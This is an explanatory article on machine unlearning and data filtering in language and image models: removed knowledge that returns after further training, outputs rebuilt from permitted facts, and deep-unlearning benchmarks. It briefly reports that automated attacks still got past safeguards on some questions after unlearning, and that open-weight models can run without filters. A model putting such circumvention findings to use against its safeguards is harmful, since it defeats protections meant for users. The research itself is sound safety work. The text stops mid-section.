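# Rebuilding Removed Harmful Outputs from Permitted Components

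## What it means to remove something from an AI model

An AI model such as a chatbot or an image generator learns from a large body of text or pictures and stores what it learns in its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. Developers want to keep some things out of the model, such as a private person's medical history, a copyrighted character, or technical material that would help someone build a weapon. They try to remove these from the model or prevent it from learning them. Both are difficult because a model can often combine things it learned to produce an output that no single piece of its training data contained. A developer may therefore remove an output but leave in the model all the components needed to rebuild it.

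*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) gives a harmless example. Suppose a model has six basic notions: ears, eyes, tails, bigness, stripes and galloping. Anything with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A big, striped cat is a tiger, and anything big and striped that gallops is a zebra. The developer then declares tigers off limits and removes the concept perfectly. The model keeps the concept of a cat, and it keeps bigness and stripes because it needs them for zebras. Whether the tiger is gone depends on what "removing" means, and people in the field use the word for several different things.

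### Before training, after training and at use

Developers can act earliest by filtering the training data, which means removing unwanted material before the model exists. Modern datasets are so large that this has to be done by a program. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage filter for sensitive biology. The filter first searches every document for keywords, which a language model compiled from about 24,000 documents on the unwanted topic. Documents with fewer than two keywords, nearly 92 percent of the main training collection, pass without further review. A classifier, a smaller model that sorts texts into categories, then sorts the rest by their content, so that a harmless article is not removed just for using words like "pathogen". A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more keywords. *Shaping capabilities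 with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes a finer filter that removes individual tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps the rest of the document.

Filtering the training data is attractive because a model cannot memorize text it was never trained on. But *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) points out that the datasets are so large that it is hard to be sure every harmful passage is gone. Developers also discover mistakes late, because they have to train a model to find out what the filter did. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes such experiments as expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback.

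Machine unlearning is the general name for methods intended to change a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge. Concept erasure is the same idea in image generators, where the target is something visible, such as an object or an artist's style. Both exist mainly because retraining a large model from scratch costs too much.

The last opportunity comes when somebody uses the model. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but a model that refuses may still hold the knowledge. They also add filters that screen the question before the model receives it and the answer before the user sees it. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognize Spiderman, so a developer who removes the character from the model must put it back elsewhere in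 the system. Filters also depend on the developer running the model, since anyone can download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and use it without a filter.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, lists filtered training data, filtered inputs and outputs, and trained refusals as examples of safety measures, but not unlearning. Researchers disagree about what counts as unlearning. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) includes instructions and filters applied when the model is used. *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (Marino, Kurmanji and Lane, 2025) restricts the term to methods that change the model's parameters. Bogen and colleagues are stricter still. They argue that most of what is called unlearning in generative AI, including changes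 to parameters, only suppresses outputs and has more in common with alignment, the training that steers a model towards intended behaviour.

### Forget set, retain set and the retrained model

The formal account of unlearning starts from the full set of training data, D. The forget set, D_f, is the part whose influence the developer wants to remove from the model, and the retain set, D_r, is the rest. A training procedure A produces the model M = A(D). An unlearning procedure U takes M and the two sets and returns a new model. The ideal result is the model that training on the retain set alone would have produced, A(D_r), which researchers often call the "gold standard".

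Chance plays a part in training. The order in which examples arrive affects the result, for instance, so two runs on the same data give different models, and a fair comparison has to be between probabilities. Marino and colleagues use a definition that they borrow from earlier work on data deletion. U is an (ε, δ)-unlearner if, for every set B of possible resulting models,

P[U(M; D_f, D_r) in B] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D_r) in B] + δ,

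and if the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. Take ε = 0.1 and δ = 0. A result that retraining would give 10 percent of the time must then turn up after unlearning between about 9 and 11 percent of the time. When ε and δ are both zero, the two procedures are statistically indistinguishable, and the unlearning is exact. Anything looser is approximate.

Exact unlearning is possible without retraining from scratch if the developer planned for it. The SISA scheme divides the data into parts and saves copies of the model during training. When someone asks to have a record deleted, the developer resumes training from a copy saved before that record was used. Qiu and colleagues say this approach provides verifiable guarantees, but it doesn't work on a model already trained in the ordinary way.

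Researchers mostly can't make this comparison for large language models, because the reference model is too expensive to train. Qiu and colleagues therefore set a looser goal, that the model should no longer memorize the content of the forget set and should keep everything else. Researchers check this by questioning the model before and after the removal. In this literature, "approximate" therefore usually means that the model now does badly on a test, and seldom that anyone has measured a small ε.

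### What the common methods do

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. After each batch of examples, the training procedure adjusts the parameters to lower the prediction error. Gradient ascent instead adjusts them to raise the error on the forget set. The method is simple but rather crude. A paragraph about tigers consists mostly of ordinary words, so raising the model's error on it can damage the model's grammar and knowledge of geography as well as its knowledge of animals. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) lists "catastrophic collapse" among the method's limitations. The usual remedy is to add a second term to the training objective that keeps the error low on the retain set or keeps the model's predictions there close to the original ones.

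Negative preference optimization (NPO) adapts a technique for teaching chatbots which of two answers people prefer. It treats the answers in the forget set as unwanted and trains the model away from them, using a copy of the original model as a reference to limit how far the parameters can move. Other methods train the model on a replacement, such as the answer "I don't know" to questions about the forget set, or a rewritten version of the forget set itself. Barez and colleagues describe how Eldan and Russinovich rewrote *Harry Potter* using a dictionary that matched every name in the books with a generic counterpart, then used the altered text for further training.

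Another method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), changes the model's internal representations of text. These are the long lists of numbers that each layer produces and later layers build on. RMU retrains a few neighbouring layers so that text from the forget set produces a representation close to a fixed random direction, which leaves the later layers only noise to build on. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, a 2025 paper, argues that this disrupts wanted knowledge along with unwanted knowledge, because the two overlap in the same representations.

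It is also unclear how much RMU removes. Barez and colleagues cite an analysis that traces a significant part of its effect to noise that enters when the model detects a harmful context. If that is right, much of the knowledge may still be in the model, behind something like a built-in filter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes unlearning methods in general as a targeted way to remove harmful capabilities, but notes that the removal can be fragile and can affect other abilities.

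Removal works somewhat differently in image generators, because the user asks in words and the target is a picture. In one form of concept erasure, the developer chooses a related concept and continues training until a request for a tiger, for example, produces the picture the model would have drawn for a cat. Ideally, this doesn't change how the model draws other striped animals, such as zebras.

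### Deleting records and preventing outputs

Much of the early work on unlearning was a response to privacy law. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data. Researchers commonly interpret this right as also covering models trained on the data, although Bogen and colleagues note that this interpretation is still debated. Destroying a model because one person asks would be extreme, and retraining it for every request would be too expensive, so researchers looked for a cheaper method.

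In privacy unlearning, the forget set is the data of the person who requested removal. It can be unclear whether that includes a family photograph or a street scene with the person in the background, but the target is still a list of items, and success is well defined. For that reason, Barez and colleagues consider this the most viable use of unlearning.

Shumailov and colleagues use the term "unlearning for content regulation" for a different aim, which is to make a model unable to do some particular thing, whichever data taught it. Suppose a developer deletes every record of a telephone number and retrains the model. This unlearning is exact, and it resolves a complaint that the developer used the record without consent. But the model has still learned from other records what telephone numbers look like and may produce the deleted one by chance, so the developer has not ensured that the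 number will never appear.

The second aim is difficult because, as Marino and colleagues write, a fact or concept may have no explicit representation in either the training data or the model. In practice, researchers who want to remove a concept collect examples of it and treat the collection as a forget set, so somebody has to decide what to include. Bogen and colleagues use Spiderman as an example. A developer could remove all the copyrighted images, but photographs of people in Spiderman costumes would remain. Also removing comic books, spiders, the human form and the colours red and blue might well work, but the model would lose a great deal that nobody wanted to remove. Bogen and colleagues see the same problem in safety, where a school chemistry course is harmless and useful but contains enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules.

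Each way of drawing the line also gives a different retrained model to compare against. The "gold standard" could be a model trained without the word "tiger", without any picture of a tiger, or without big cats. Exact removal guarantees only that the influence of the chosen records is gone, so it does not determine which of these models the developer should want.

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) starts from what a model should retain, which is every fact separate from the target. No one has written down this huge collection, yet it limits what the model should forget. They found that existing datasets do not mark the boundary between the two in any detail, and built one that does for some factual subjects. A survey, *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), still lists what to erase and what to preserve among the field's persistent challenges.

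### Outputs that the training data did not contain

Even a very long forget set may not solve the problem, because models can do more than repeat what they have read or seen. They can also combine concepts that never occurred together in their training, an ability called compositional generalization. An image generator that has learned pandas from some pictures and bicycles from others may well draw a panda on a bicycle. A developer cannot simply switch this ability off for one unwanted combination, and much of a model's usefulness depends on it. Bogen and colleagues describe a closely related case. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on images with Creative Commons licences, which include no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, yet it produces recognizable likenesses of him when asked. This is not purely an example of combination, because the licensed images include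 personal photographs in which the character appears, at Disney World for instance. But it shows that a model can generalize from holiday snapshots to a cartoon, and that a forget set that seems complete can easily miss something.

In-context learning lets a language model perform a task or apply a definition given in a user's text, without any change to its parameters and even if its training data contained nothing of the kind. For example, a user can tell a model with no concept of a tiger that tigers are large striped cats, then ask how they might hunt. The user supplies the missing concept, and the model answers using the knowledge it has kept. A search tool can also supply missing information. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models, which lacked the removed biology, could still use such information when it appeared in their context. Shumailov and colleagues consider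 in-context learning reason enough to doubt that even exact unlearning can regulate what a model produces.

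## Why perfect removal may not be enough

When a model produces something its developer removed, the output alone doesn't show how the model arrived at it. The cause may be residual knowledge, which the unlearning method hid from ordinary questions but left in the parameters. Or it may be reassembly, in which the removal worked but the model put the output together from components that nobody removed. A better unlearning method could fix residual knowledge, but not reassembly.

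### Telling the two apart

Testing the retrained model, A(D_r), distinguishes the two cases. If it produces the removed output, no unlearning method can help, because unlearning can at best match this model. If only the unlearned model produces the output, the removal was incomplete. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) give the same rule in *Position*, a paper on the overuse of the word "unlearning": unlearning should remove only the capabilities that the retrained model lacks, because those are leftover influence of the forget set.

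A developer can push a model below that standard, for example by training it to refuse. In *Position*, Yoon and colleagues count this as a different task because the goal comes from a policy about what the model may say, not from a list of data. The dispute is partly about words, but it matters in practice because a developer who wants to prevent descriptions of a tiger, even though the retrained model could produce them, has to keep a model that still has all the components from combining them.

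The comparison is fair only if the retrained model also gets any hint or further training that the unlearned model needed to produce the output.

Researchers seldom test removal by retraining a model from scratch, because retraining is expensive. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) ran a version of this test on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They collected 50-token passages that a model could complete word for word from the first half, deleted every exact copy from the training data, and retrained from scratch. The new models still completed about 40 percent of the passages. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1 percent.

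A retrained model that produces the removed output has not necessarily reassembled it. Many of the passages that models still produced after removal had near copies in the data that the exact filter missed. Others were simple patterns, such as counting, which a model can continue without having seen that sequence, and only these come close to reassembly. Liu and colleagues also got models to complete passages that appeared in the training data only as shorter fragments. This is literal reassembly, but someone needed the whole passage to make the fragments.

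### Knowledge that never left

Researchers who lack the resources to retrain a model can instead study knowledge that a retrained model could not have. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) chose facts that nobody can guess from one another, such as the years of major twentieth-century events. They unlearned a set of these facts, trained the model again on most of them, and tested it on the rest. Any recovery on the rest must therefore come from knowledge the model still held. For facts from the model's main training, accuracy returned to at least 88 percent of what the original model reached after the same further training. As a control, they took a model that had never seen their list of invented birthdays and trained it on most of the list. It did little better than guessing on the rest.

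In one exception, two of the three unlearning methods kept recovery below 35 percent when the model had learned the birthdays in a short extra round of training. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge added so late is superficial and easy to reverse. Experiments that teach a model invented facts and then remove them may therefore make unlearning look more effective than it is.

Image generators have a similar problem, which Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) call concept resurgence in *Unstable Unlearning*. They used seven methods to erase concepts from Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, then continued training it on pictures of other things, as a developer might in an ordinary update. After erasing 100 celebrities, they used pictures of other celebrities, and after erasing cars, ships and birds, they used pictures of other objects. The table gives the percentage of images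 in which a classifier recognized the erased concept before and after this training.

| Erasure method | Celebrities, before | Celebrities, after | Objects, before | Objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 | 95.0 | 19.2 | 99.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 | 96.5 | 0.0 | 35.5 |
| SalUn | 36.3 | 93.9 | 83.1 | 91.3 |
| SHS | 7.5 | 89.3 | 39.9 | 99.9 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.2 | 99.5 |
| MACE | 4.2 | 39.1 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
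| UCE | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

The regained faces clearly seem to come from residual knowledge, although nobody trained a Stable Diffusion model without these celebrities for comparison. A model can't learn what one particular person looks like from portraits of other people. And if the new pictures had taught the model the missing faces, the model erased with UCE would have regained them too. The evidence for objects is less clear, because trucks were not among the three erased objects, and a model that can still draw trucks may already have much of what it needs to draw a car.

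Suriyakumar and colleagues also prove a result about a simplified, linear image generator. Let C be the directions in the model's parameter space that belong to the erased concept, and S the directions in which the further training moves the model. The part of that movement that falls within C has a size of at least

2 · √(1 − α_t) · √γ(S, C),

where γ measures how far S and C overlap, and α_t is smaller when the model is working on a noisier version of the picture. If γ is above zero, some of the concept comes back. The proof assumes that the erasure left nothing at all in C, so what it describes is a model learning the concept afresh from whatever the new pictures have in common with it. A model that had never learned the concept could do the same. For closely related concepts, then, some resurgence may be ordinary learning, and only a retrained model could show how much.

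UCE's good results in the table don't show that it removes more than the other methods. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes methods that steer a model around a concept from methods that destroy its knowledge of the concept, and places UCE in the first group. After UCE, a classifier found the erased concept in 4.4 percent of images from ordinary requests, but in 71.2 percent when the researchers searched for an input that would bring the concept back. After gradient ascent, the figure was 0.6 percent in both cases, but accuracy on unrelated concepts was 52.2 percent, compared with 75.0 percent after UCE.

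Benign relearning is the return of removed knowledge to a language model after harmless training. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that it depends more on the form of the sentences in the harmless text than on their topic. They made a model unlearn ten authors from a collection of questions and answers about 200 invented ones. Further training on other facts about those ten authors brought back few of their names, while training on questions with the same wording about different authors brought back many more. In another experiment, a model had unlearned *Harry Potter*, and training it on meaningless filler text restored its answers about as well as training it on descriptions of Harry Potter. The filler contained no information about Harry Potter, so the model must have retained the answers after unlearning.

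Yoon and colleagues write that a perfectly unlearned model should be immune to benign relearning. This is surely true if the removed item is an invented author's name. It is less certain if the item is a concept that overlaps with permitted ones, because even a retrained model might learn part of it from harmless data.

Residual knowledge is easiest to see in networks small enough for researchers to interpret their parameters. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, trained two-layer networks to recognize logical clauses, such as "inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on". Each clause stands for a concept, and the parameters show how the network encodes it. The researchers erased one clause with three methods until the network no longer recognized it at all, then compared the parameters before and after.

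Gradient ascent and the task vector method both left the encoding of the clause almost unchanged. The task vector method trains a copy of the model further on the target, then moves the original model's parameters in the opposite direction. Further training on only other clauses brought the erased clause back in 46 percent of runs after gradient ascent and 83 percent after the task vector method. The parameters moved back almost exactly along the path the erasure had taken, which is hard to explain as random drift.

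With the remaining method, distillation, the clause never returned under this training. Distillation trains a new network to imitate the old one on permitted examples only, so it is the closest of the three to retraining without the forget set. By the test above, the other two methods had left residual knowledge. However, the distilled networks also failed to learn the clause within the time limit when the new data mixed it with all the others, so part of their resistance may be that a trained network has trouble learning anything more. These runs also don't test reassembly, because the clauses shared no inputs and the network had nothing to build the missing one from.

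### The tiger argument

Apart perhaps from the cars, all of these failures are faults of the method, and a perfect method would avoid them. Shumailov and colleagues make an argument that applies even to a perfect method. In their example of the tiger and the zebra, they call the six basic notions axioms and the three animals theorems. They argue that complex concepts consist of simpler ones, as the tiger consists of a cat, bigness and stripes. They add that the model needs the simpler concepts for permitted purposes, since it can't describe a zebra without stripes, and that it can combine the concepts it has. The model could therefore still rebuild the tiger after perfect removal, having lost little more than the name.

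In *UnUnlearning* the user completes the tiger through in-context learning. If M is the original model, M′ the unlearned one and X a question about tigers, the claim is that

M(X) ≈ M′(prompt + X).

A retrained model would respond to the prompt in the same way, so this is reassembly with some outside help. Shumailov and colleagues say it works only if enough of the underlying knowledge remains. They add that it is often hard to foresee what follows from a set of harmless facts. Because reassembly is possible and hard to foresee, they want developers to filter a model's inputs and outputs even after exact unlearning.

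Barez and colleagues extend the claim from concepts to capabilities. They argue that a model may rebuild a removed capability, such as one in computer security, by recombining harmless knowledge that it kept, or might achieve the same end in a way that nobody thought to remove. They reason that a fact is fairly local in a model, while a capability comes from many pieces of knowledge working together, often from different fields, so no single piece can be taken out to remove it. This is plausible, but they report no experiment of their own. The studies they cite on resurfacing capabilities, including Deeb and Roger's, are mostly about residual knowledge, which is a different problem.

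### Facts A, B and C

The same argument works for single facts. Suppose a model knows two things:

- A: Anna was born in the same year as Ben.
- B: Ben was born in 1985.

Suppose a model has learned other facts that together imply C, that Anna was born in 1985. Anna asks the developer to remove her year of birth, and the developer deletes C completely. A model that can reason may still work out the year from the other facts. The developer then has three options.

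One option is to remove A or B as well. This works, but it also removes something that nobody objected to. Without B, the model can no longer give Ben's age. If Anna also has a twin whose year of birth is in the data, the developer has to remove that connection too. In the tiger example, removing stripes would also remove the zebra.

Another option is to disable the model's ability to draw inferences. The model would then keep A and B but never derive C. It would also be nearly useless, because it needs the same ability to apply a rule to a user's case or find an error in a calculation.

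The last option is to disable inference for this pair only. The model would have to learn a general rule along with an arbitrary exception, and training tends to favour simple rules. The exception is likely to be either too narrow, so that rewording the question gets around it, or too broad, so that the model also stops combining facts about other people. Peleg and colleagues call these two failures under-forgetting and over-forgetting. The model would also have to recognize the forbidden pair in order to treat it differently, just as a filter against Spiderman has to recognize Spiderman. Neither this option nor a general ban on inference stops a person who learns A and B from drawing the conclusion unaided.

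It is also unclear how much belongs to C. *Position*, by Yoon and colleagues, asks whether a model that forgets that Paris is the capital of France should also stop saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. A developer can compute everything that follows from a set of facts (their deductive closure), but must first decide which facts and rules to include, and the training data doesn't determine that choice.

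### How well the premises hold

The premise that models can combine what they know has some direct support. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes experiments on whether a model could infer censored knowledge from hints scattered across its training data. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model only on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and use this to answer other questions, without writing out any reasoning. However, the model already knew about Paris from its earlier training. It only had to match the clues to an existing concept, which is easier than rebuilding one that has been removed.

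Models did worse in other experiments. *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) reports that models had difficulty drawing conclusions from facts they had learned separately in training, but did so easily when the prompt contained the facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews work on the "compositionality gap", the tendency of models to recall each of two facts but fail a question that connects them. In Anna's case, a model may identify Ben in its early layers but not use that result in later ones.

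Small models can fail to combine facts even when the prompt contains them. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test very similar to Anna's. The prompt gives the birth years of three people, says who else was born in the same year as each, and asks for the birth year of one of those others. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, were right about 50 percent of the time at best, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

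These results offer developers little reassurance, because a safety measure that depends on a model failing to connect two facts becomes weaker as models improve. The models in that test were small by current standards and had only general training, yet the largest showed the first signs of being able to connect facts this way. Today's leading models are much larger, and their developers train them to reason in written steps, so a model can write down both A and B before it answers.

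The premise that complex things consist of simpler ones has a more lasting exception. Some knowledge is isolated detail that doesn't follow from anything else. Deeb and Roger make this precise. Let Y be the answer to a question and θ the model's parameters before unlearning. An unlearning procedure U has removed the answer when the mutual information between the new parameters and the answer is zero:

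I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

Perfect removal means that the model's parameters would look the same, apart from chance, if the true answer had been different. This definition covers only questions whose answers are practically impossible to guess. A model can infer from general knowledge that the World Health Organization is not a million years old, but not whether it was founded in 1948 or 1949. Perfect removal is enough for such details as long as no other copy exists.

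The definitions in the tiger example are too short to show this exception. Under them, a zebra counts as a cat because it has ears, eyes and a tail, and as a tiger because it is also big and striped. Telling a zebra from a tiger takes more detail, some of which may appear only in texts about tigers. If those texts were removed, a model could still work out the general idea of a large striped cat, but it couldn't deduce how many tigers live in India.

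There is also evidence that harmful outputs have more in common than their components. In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) made models unlearn harmful answers to 100 questions, then tested them on 100 different harmful questions. Attempts to get around the models' safeguards succeeded on more than 70 percent of these unseen questions before unlearning and, in many tests, on less than 10 percent afterwards. To explain this "ripple effect", they argue that the model represents harmful answers in similar ways, whatever the topic, and that such answers share phrases and steps, so removing some affects the others.

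This seems to support disabling only the forbidden combination. The harmful answers had gone, and the models still gave useful answers to at least 97 percent of harmless questions on closely related topics, so the components were mostly intact. But a model retrained without those 100 answers would almost certainly still answer the other 100 questions. Unlearning had pushed the models below the level of a retrained model, which counts as suppression under the stricter definition. Even the opening words of a typical helpful answer became very unlikely when the request was harmful but stayed likely when it was harmless, which suggests that the models had learned to recognize harmful requests as a category.

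After suppression, one type of automated attack still succeeded on 7 to 52 percent of the unseen questions, depending on the model and method. Zhang and colleagues found that many failures involved dispersed harmful knowledge. For instance, a persuasive article full of false claims can take countless forms and doesn't depend on any particular fact that a developer could remove. Implicit harm, such as bias in how a model sorts people's profiles, was also difficult to suppress, as were requests whose harmfulness depends on the context. In these cases, a model can build the harmful output mostly from permitted components. One method also raised a model's refusal rate on harmless but suspicious-looking questions from 4 to almost 30 percent, though another raised it only to about 5 percent.

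### Everything, or only some things

A capable model can't rebuild everything a developer removes, so the tiger argument supports at most a weaker claim. However well a model reasons, it can't deduce a deleted telephone number or the name of an invented author, because the remaining data doesn't determine them.

The weak claim is that a capable model can rebuild some removed outputs. This is true even if the unlearning method is good. Anna's year of birth, for example, follows from two permitted facts, and a model that connects them will find it. The weak claim is enough to support Shumailov and colleagues' conclusion that unlearning can't regulate content without other measures. It doesn't establish how many harmful outputs can be rebuilt this way. Models trained on filtered data are probably the best place to look for an answer, since they closely resemble the retrained model in the test.

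Some harmful knowledge can probably be rebuilt from permitted data, while some depends on details that the permitted data doesn't supply. Deeb and Roger had to filter a standard set of questions about hazardous knowledge before using it, because some questions tested skills and others depended on the same pieces of information. The remaining questions were separate enough for their experiment. A developer who wants to remove a particular output therefore has to find out whether it depends on at least one detail that the rest of the data doesn't supply. If so, removing that detail may be enough. Otherwise, the developer has to remove something permitted or rely on suppression.

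## Removing a fact and the facts that imply it

A developer might accept losing one or two permitted facts along with each target, but would not accept losing most of a subject.

In 2024, researchers formally defined this kind of removal and called it deep unlearning. The model has to lose the target fact and enough of its supporting facts that nobody can infer the target from what remains. This is stricter than exact unlearning, which would leave the facts about Ben that reveal Anna's year of birth.

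### Facts, rules and what follows from them

The definition treats a model's knowledge as a set of facts, K. Each fact is a triple of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Mara, husband, Oskar), which means Mara's husband is Oskar. A set of rules, R, specifies which facts follow from which others. The deductive closure, Ω(K, R), is the set that results from applying the rules to K, adding the facts they produce, and repeating until nothing new appears.

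Suppose that an unlearning method removes a set of facts U. It has deeply unlearned the target k if

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R),

which means that the target is not among the facts that follow from what is left.

A small invented family shows how this works. Mara and Oskar have two children, Theo and Ines, and the developer wants to remove the fact that Mara's child is Theo. This is the target, k. The model also has five other facts about the family:

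1. Mara's husband is Oskar.
2. Oskar's child is Theo.
3. Mara's child is Ines.
4. Ines's brother is Theo.
5. Oskar's child is Ines.

In addition, it has the year of birth, birthplace and job of all four people, so K contains 18 facts. There are two rules, which assume that nobody has stepchildren or half-siblings:

- If X's husband is Y and Y's child is Z, then X's child is Z.
- If X's child is Y and Y's brother is Z, then X's child is Z.

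Deleting only k achieves nothing, because facts 1 and 2 together imply it, and so do facts 3 and 4. Removing one fact from each pair may not be enough either. If the developer removes facts 2 and 3, fact 5 has to go as well, because facts 4 and 5 together imply fact 2, which combines with fact 1 to give k again.

A minimal deep unlearning set is a set of facts whose removal makes the target impossible to infer, and restoring any one of them makes the target available again. This family has four such sets: {k, 1, 3}, {k, 1, 4}, {k, 2, 4} and {k, 2, 3, 5}. The last has four facts while the others have three, so a minimal set is not always the smallest one.

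Removing either set satisfies the definition, but the choice matters to the people concerned. Removing {k, 1, 3} leaves Mara with no family, while removing {k, 2, 4} keeps her marriage and her daughter but separates Theo from everyone.

Listing every minimal set is impractical in a larger family, so the researchers used an approximate search. It starts with the target and considers every way in which the rules could produce it. For each of these, it adds one of the required facts to the removal set, then treats the added facts in the same way. Finally, it restores any fact that didn't need to be removed. Different choices lead to different sets. The researchers proved that every set the search returns is minimal, though it may not find every minimal set. In their own data, it found between 6 and 17 minimal sets for more than half of the targets.

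### Recall and accuracy

An unlearning method changes parameters and doesn't delete facts from a list, so the researchers have to question the model afterwards to learn which facts are gone. They then compare these facts, U, with the minimal sets. If M is the collection of minimal sets for the target, recall is

recall = max over U* in M of |U ∩ U*| / |U*|,

or the proportion of the closest minimal set that the method removed. Accuracy uses the same closest set, U*:

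accuracy = |(K \ U*) \ U| / |K \ U*|.

This is the proportion of all the other facts that the model kept.

Suppose a method removes k and facts 2 and 3, and also damages the model's memory of Theo's birthplace. It has removed a third of {k, 1, 4}, two thirds of both {k, 1, 3} and {k, 2, 4}, and three quarters of {k, 2, 3, 5}, so its recall is 0.75. Of the 14 facts outside that last set, the model kept 13, which gives an accuracy of 0.93. The target still follows from facts 1, 4 and 5 despite these high scores.

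Any successful removal must include at least one whole minimal set, so if the list of minimal sets is complete, a recall below 1 always means that the target fact is still available. A recall of 0.75 means the method is getting closer, but it doesn't mean the fact is 75 percent safe.

Accuracy can also make a method look better than it is, because it counts only the damage beyond what the chosen minimal set requires. A method that removed exactly {k, 2, 3, 5} would score 1 on both measures, although the model would have lost three permitted facts.

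### What the first experiment found

The researchers tested four unlearning methods on their dataset, EDU-RELAT, which describes 100 fictitious people with 400 facts about family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules. The people are fairly realistic. For example, parents are a plausible age when their children are born, and people's jobs suit the period when they lived.

They trained four language models, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, until the models memorized the dataset. They then unlearned 55 family facts separately, starting from the full model each time. Three of the methods were gradient ascent, NPO and the task vector method. The fourth, named after the *Harry Potter* experiment, resembles the task vector method but adjusts the model's next-word probabilities instead of its parameters.

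With all four methods, stronger unlearning generally raises recall and lowers accuracy. The table gives each method's average accuracy once its recall had reached at least 0.8.

| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | Harry Potter method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

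To remove a single fact, even the best result, 0.77, lost 23 percent of the facts the model should have kept. When the researchers instead required an accuracy of at least 0.8, no method achieved a recall above 0.75. The real loss may be greater, since a recall of 0.8 can still leave the target deducible from the remaining facts. But the search may have missed a minimal set closer to what a method removed, in which case the method's true recall was higher than measured.

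Gradient ascent could remove the target alone with little damage, so most of the damage came from removing the supporting facts. Some targets required removing more than ten supporting facts. The damage was greatest among the facts closest to the target. After gradient ascent, the two Llama models kept more than 80 percent of biographical facts but only about 60 percent of family relationships.

Each method received only the target fact, so any supporting facts that disappeared did so as a side effect. The experiment shows that this side effect is an unreliable way to remove the facts that imply the target, but not that deep unlearning is impossible. The larger models did somewhat better, possibly because they represent the connections between facts more clearly, so that damage to one fact is more likely to reach the facts that support it. A later version of the work added real-world facts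 that follow from others in a single step, and current methods had the same difficulty.

### Facts without fixed rules

The rules in EDU-RELAT are certain and complete, which is rarely true of ordinary knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of removing from a model the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano, but leaving the facts that it has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. The remaining facts don't prove that Mount Fuji is a volcano, since meteorites also make craters, but few people would hesitate to draw that conclusion. Similarly, someone who signs a company's executive decisions and attends its board meetings may well be its chief executive.

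Wei and colleagues therefore replace the closure, which either contains a fact or doesn't, with a score. A judge looks at the facts the model still has and its confidence in each, then rates from 0 to 5 how strongly they support the target. The developer chooses a threshold γ, and unlearning succeeds if the score is at most γ. In the experiments the judge was a language model, and its ratings on 50 targets correlated strongly with those of three PhD students. Some disagreements arose because the students had overlooked a connection among 50 to 100 facts.

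The researchers chose 200 real facts that each of two models knew, from a public database built largely from Wikipedia, and tried to remove them with five unlearning methods. They then measured how far the judge's score fell, first for the target fact alone and then with its supporting facts included. Including the supporting facts reduced the measured effectiveness by at least 20 percent in most of the 40 combinations of model, method and training set-up, and by over 30 percent in more than half. Unlearning also looked more effective when the researchers ignored facts that a model held only weakly.

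However, some of this remaining support is fairly weak. In one case, a model no longer had high confidence that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, a building in Toronto. It still associated the firm with Brookfield Office Properties and still identified that company as the building's owner. The judge inferred the missing fact from these two, but a property company may own buildings by many architects. The score therefore counts good guesses along with valid deductions. Counting guesses is reasonable if the aim is to keep a secret, because a good guess can expose it, but it makes the score weaker evidence that a model can reliably rebuild what it lost.

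Wei and colleagues also found a trade-off much like the one in EDU-RELAT. When a model kept at least 80 percent of its answers about nearby facts, it usually kept most of the supporting facts too. Methods that removed more of the supporting facts tended to damage the model's knowledge of nearby facts.

### Choosing which facts to cut

If unlearning methods don't find the supporting facts by themselves, a developer can look for those facts first and add them to the forget set. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for this called DUMIC (Deep Unlearning via Minimum Inferential Cuts). DUMIC only selects the facts to forget, and an ordinary method such as gradient ascent then unlearns them.

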